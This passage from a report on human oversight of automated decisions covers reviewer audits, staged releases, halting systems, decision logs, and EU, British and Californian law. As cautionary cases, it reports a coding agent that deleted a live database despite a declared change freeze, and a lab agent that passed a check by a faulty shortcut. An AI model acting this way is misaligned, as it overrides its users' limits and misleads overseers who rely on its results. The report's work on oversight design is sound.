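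| Independence | Reviewers don't belong to the team that builds or runs the system | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | Somebody can stop the system before the harm is done | Time to halt in drills |

The airport data support using seeded faults to compare reviewers. The other indicators are sensible but untested, and some need a lot of data. For example, Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, but a week without overrides is weak evidence of this when errors are rare. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 random decisions a day and catches 70% of errors has a 35% chance of finding none in a five-day week.

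Review times can give a quicker warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A check on review times would have flagged Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per rejected claim. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers have no output targets and don't benefit from approving the work.

### Staged release and caps

In a staged release, a new version of the software decides a small share of cases before it takes over the rest. Ghanem recommends this for security fixes written by AI, with an automatic return to the old version if something goes wrong. Suppose a new version decides 1,000 of 100,000 daily cases, and reviewers check 100 of those 1,000 each day and catch 70% of the errors they see. On average, the new version will have made about 14 errors by the time reviewers catch one. If it decided all 100,000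 cases, the same 100 daily reviews would catch one only after about 1,430 errors. Reviewers would need the same number of days on average in both cases, so the staged release cuts the harm done in that time to a hundredth.

A trial delays improvements for most people, and a short one can miss rare faults. After two weeks of this trial, a fault that affects one decision in 1,000 would have a 38% chance of going unnoticed. The trial cases should be chosen at random, because a single office may not handle the kind of claim that goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same gradual approach to permissions, with fewer approvals required once an agent has proved reliable.

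A cap limits how many decisions of one kind a system can make in an hour. If an agency's system normally stops about 20 benefits an hour, a cap of 40 would limit the harm from a fault that would otherwise stop 2,000. Reaching the cap would also alert somebody. However, the cap would delay some valid decisions during a genuine surge, and it wouldn't prevent a fault from stopping the wrong 20 benefits.

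### Delays and the authority to stop

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor in deciding what a machine may do alone. He describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The data survived only because the platform had a snapshot. The company then separated live data from test data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

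Restoring a snapshot of the data cannot undo an eviction, so an agency should wait before it takes a step that could lead to one. For example, it could write to claimants 14 days before their benefits stop and check their replies in that time. If it stops 100 benefits a day worth $20 a day each, the delay costs up to $28,000 a day in payments that it may have to recover. The delay protects people only if somebody looks for errors during it. In Michigan, the agency treated a failure to reply by the deadline as proof of fraud, so the deadline did not protect people who missed it.

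Some actions can't wait, such as blocking an attack on a computer network. Ghanem would let the machine act immediately, within limits a named person has set, and have the block expire automatically. A benefit agency could likewise let an urgent suspension lapse after a week unless a person confirms it.

Stopping the whole system has to be quick, because a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day will make about 8,300 more if it takes two hours to halt. Passi and Singh want organisations to name the people who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or order it to repeat its work. Ghanem also recommends regular drills, with a record of how long each halt took. A drill should also test what happens after the halt, because stopping all benefit payments could do more harm than the fault. The agency might instead return to the previous version or stop only one kind of decision.

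*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents, especially if their actions are irreversible. This is a good reason to combine the switch with delays and caps. A switch also doesn't help if nobody notices that it is needed.

### Logs that allow past cases to be reopened

When an organisation corrects one error, it must also find the earlier victims of the same fault before it can give them a remedy. For each decision, it needs a record of the data as they were at the time, the software version, the result and any later change. Allegheny County still had the inputs that its child-welfare tool had lost, so researchers could work out what score the tool should have shown.

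Logs can also reveal that an agent reached an acceptable result by a faulty method. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result was within the permitted range and would have passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps.

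Few people can read such logs in full. In another example from Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Passi and Singh propose letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Organisations that buy agents should also secure access to the vendor's logs and the right to an independent review. An agent's own summary is not enough, because it can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues would compare it with the raw record of what the agent did.

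Keeping detailed logs means storing personal data for longer, and a log can't contain what the system never received. But logs let an organisation measure delays. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the time from an agent's action to its correction into the waits for a flag, a review and a repair. A surge of flags could lengthen the wait for a review even if the monitors work perfectly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies also report what share of randomly selected outputs had defects, and how long the defects took to discover, by severity.

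### A design for 300 reviews a day

Suppose a benefit system makes 100,000 decisions a day and 1,000 are wrong. Of these, 600 are ordinary errors that a reviewer could see in the file. Another 100 involve income from abroad, which is also in the file, but the system is fully confident in those decisions. The remaining 300 can't be detected from the file, for example because an employer reported the wrong wages. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors they could see. Of the decisions the system flags, a quarter are wrong.

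The agency has six hours of review time a day, enough for 300 reviews of 72 seconds. It could divide them like this:

| Part | Reviews' worth of time | Would find | Would not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 120 | About 21 ordinary errors a day | Confident errors, or errors with no trace in the file |
| Random audit | 100 | One error every two days, including a foreign-income error after about two weeks | Errors with no trace in the file; most very rare errors |
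| Seeded errors | 20 | A fall in the reviewers' catch rate | Any real error, or weakness on kinds nobody seeded |
| Outcome checks | 60 (six cases at 12 minutes each) | One wrongly stopped benefit every three days | Errors in decisions that it doesn't check |

The flagged cases should include complaints and replies to the agency's letters. In the random audit, reviewers decide each case before they see the system's answer. The audit is the only part that can estimate how common visible errors are across all decisions, and the estimate needs correcting for the errors that reviewers miss.

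The agency puts half of the seeded errors among the flagged cases and half in the audit, because reviewers may check the two differently. After ten days, it knows the share of seeded errors caught in each to within about nine percentage points. If several reviewers share the work, it takes longer to tell which of them need training.

For an outcome check, a reviewer phones the claimant or the employer. If the agency spread its six daily checks over all decisions, it would find an error that doesn't show in the file only about once every eight weeks. It therefore picks the six cases at random from the 500 benefits the system proposes to stop each day, assuming that 5% of those proposals are wrong for reasons missing from the file. The 14-day delay gives the agency time to prevent the harm in the cases it checks. Wrongful approvals would need separate checks.

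*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that people who looked at what users saw found about 70% of 22 incidents in a deployed agent system, while automated tests found almost none. Audits based on past failures would have blocked 87% of repeats but prevented no new kinds of failure. The evidence comes from one deployment, but it supports having people look for new faults and using software to check for old ones.

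Together, the four parts correct only about 22 of the 1,000 daily errors. If the agency used all 300 reviews on flagged decisions, it might correct about 50, but it would never discover the foreign-income fault, which causes 100 errors a day. The random audit justifies the reviews it uses only if somebody investigates the errors it finds.

When the audit finds the first foreign-income error, the agency should search its log for similar cases. The system decides about 500 such claims a day, too many for the team to review, so the agency stops it from deciding them until engineers repair the fault. If the fault began two weeks earlier, the log contains about 7,000 claims that it may have affected. Running these through the repaired software would identify roughly 1,400 whose result changes. A person can check those in about 12 days using the time set aside for flagged cases, starting with the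 claims of people who have lost their benefits. The agency then adds a few of the errors to its seeds and tests every new version for the same fault.

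## What does the law require of human oversight?

The law rarely requires a person to approve every automated decision. The EU's AI Act will require companies to build certain systems so that people can monitor, correct and stop them. Privacy laws in the EU, Britain and California often let the person affected object or ask someone to reconsider the case. None of these laws explicitly requires evidence that reviewers catch errors.

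### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's main rule on oversight covers systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

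The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The second column below suggests what this could mean for a benefit system that makes 100,000 decisions a day.

| Overseers must be able to | In the benefit system |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and malfunctions | They know the error rate for different kinds of claim, including claims that nobody flagged |
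| Remain aware of automation bias | They see their own results on seeded errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | They know how often a claim with a confidence score of 0.99 is wrong |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | They can reopen a claim and restore a benefit |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | They can return to the previous version without cutting off everyone's payments |

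The requirement on automation bias is weak, because people can know about the bias and still have it, as the knee-scan experiment suggests. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

It is still unclear whether an organisation can comply by reviewing patterns instead of individual decisions. The wording permits this reading, since the first four paragraphs don't require overseers to see each output. The fifth does, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators could have written a similar rule for benefit decisions if they had wanted someone to approve each one.

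Early guidance is consistent with this. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses an automatic system for granting aid as an example. It describes human intervention in every decision as often "not possible or desirable" and recommends stricter checks where people have less control. A draft European standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate sections on retrospective review, intervention after an alert, continuous monitoring, and cases where people cannot intervene in real time. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN.

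However, reviewing patterns alone is unlikely to be enough. Overseers must be able to reverse a particular output, so an agency that finds a fault during an audit must be able to reopen the affected claims. If the system's decisions can lead to evictions, a purely retrospective audit also fits badly with the aim of preventing harm. Checking decisions during a delay before benefits stop would fit that aim better.

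### When the duty applies, and to what

Article 14 should have applied to many high-risk systems from August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services.
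- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

A provider that put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, even if their design stayed the same.

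Only some of the systems discussed so far are high-risk:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits | Yes |
| Credit scoring, selection of job applicants, university admissions | Generally yes |
| Health insurance | Yes for setting prices and assessing risk; claims are not clearly covered |
| Social media filters | Not listed; the Digital Services Act has separate rules |
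| Software agents | Depends on what they do |
| Mastitis alerts, weed detection | Probably not |
| Detection of people near a driverless machine | Probably yes, but under machinery law |

*AI Omnibus deal*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, points out that providers can decide that some systems in the listed fields are not high-risk. They cannot do this for systems that profile people, as many benefit and hiring systems do.

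The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 14 would therefore probably not have applied to MiDAS, Robodebt or Cigna's PxDx.

Farm machines could be high-risk only through the rules on products, and mainly if their AI is a safety component. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A sprayer that misses a pigweed doesn't normally endanger anyone. A milking robot's decision to keep abnormal milk out of the tank is less clear, because it concerns food. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the guidelines treat collision detection in machinery as a safety component,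 but not crop yield forecasting.

Under the Omnibus, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, even for safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the Commission to add matching rules to the machinery regulation, which already covers the supervision of driverless machines. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that workers can die if such AI fails. Whether they lose any protection depends on how closely the Commission copies the original duties.

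### The right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, and it covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

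In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one, which the wording seems to allow. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If SCHUFA's argument had been accepted, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA said it had not made the decision.

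Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Cigna's hurried doctors would have failed this test. The rate at which reviewers agree with a system is less conclusive. The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate would be reasonable if the system were right about 95% of the time, but alarming if it were right 70% of the time. The EDPS proposes that organisations treat a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

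Even if an organisation audits a random sample of decisions, the ones nobody reviews are still fully automated and need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The audit may help the organisation comply with the AI Act, but a claimant's right to human intervention doesn't depend on whether the audit selected their case.

### Britain and California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Regulations under California's consumer privacy law give businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply.

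| | European Union | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated significant decisions | Forbidden, with exceptions | Generally allowed, with strict limits on the use of sensitive data | Allowed after notice |
| What people can request | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Much the same | An explanation, and usually an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
| Applies to public agencies | Yes | Yes | No |

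In Britain, a decision is fully automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define that term further. Under California's more precise rules, a reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers do all this for every case falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Few high-volume systems could truly meet that standard, so the regulator will need evidence such as review times to identify reviewers who approve decisions without analysing them.

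Britain's reform shifts much of the protection from before the decision to after it, when people have to contest it themselves. Few Medicare Advantage patients appealed, so a right to contest may leave most errors uncorrected. The reform is more practical for high-volume systems, though, because an organisation can automate harmless decisions without first fitting them into one of three exceptions.

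### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies, of which some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green cites research suggesting that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, such as recognising a wrong prediction and overriding it. He concludes that the policies give a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt flawed algorithms and lets the agencies and vendors responsible blame the staff who operate them.

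Much of the evidence on catch rates supports the first step of Green's argument. The Cigna case illustrates the second, since its doctors' signatures made the process look like proper medical review. But the hotline staff in Allegheny County and the law students reviewing default judgments showed that people don't always fail. The argument is also weaker against random audits, which don't depend on reviewers catching every error.

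The EDPS largely shares Green's diagnosis. Its 2025 paper, which offers no legal interpretation, lists twelve mistaken assumptions in three groups:

- **About the system:** it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **About people working with it:** automation doesn't influence their judgment; a supervised system isn't automated; they have the authority to decide; people and machines together do better; they have adequate means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for the system's defects.
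- **About the people themselves:** they know what to do, they are able to do it, and they have the right intentions.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some managers discouraged or forbade this. Explaining an AI's recommendations can also make decisions worse. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. An EU study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending found that they were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests first.

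The EDPS describes one response, a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, publish tests of how well oversight works, and answer to the courts. These measures would help most where overseers have poor incentives. They wouldn't supply evidence missing from the file, and rotation could remove experienced people.

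Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then to obtain democratic approval before adopting the system. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits from automation. But a test before launch can't show how reviewers will perform after two years of seeing few errors, so the agency would have to keep testing them.

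### Checklists or tests?

Regulators also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. In one, an auditor works through a checklist, which might cover whether overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could pass every item even if its reviewers catch almost no errors.

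The alternative is to test overseers by having them monitor the system for a set time and measuring whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This requires experts in human behaviour, and results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often organisations should repeat the tests, or whether software updates and staff changes call for new ones. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by testing overseers where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that small businesses may avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

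A test need not take long where the right answer is clear. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, about 150 seeded errors give an 80% chance of showing that their catch rate is above 60%. With one seeded error in every 15 cases, a reviewer who handles 300 cases a day would see that many in seven or eight days. Fairness is harder to test, as Langer and colleagues point out, because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

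A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but checking for automation bias calls for a test, and a signed training record is a poor substitute. The draft European standard covers awareness of the bias and testing for it in separate sections, so the final version could require more than a training record.
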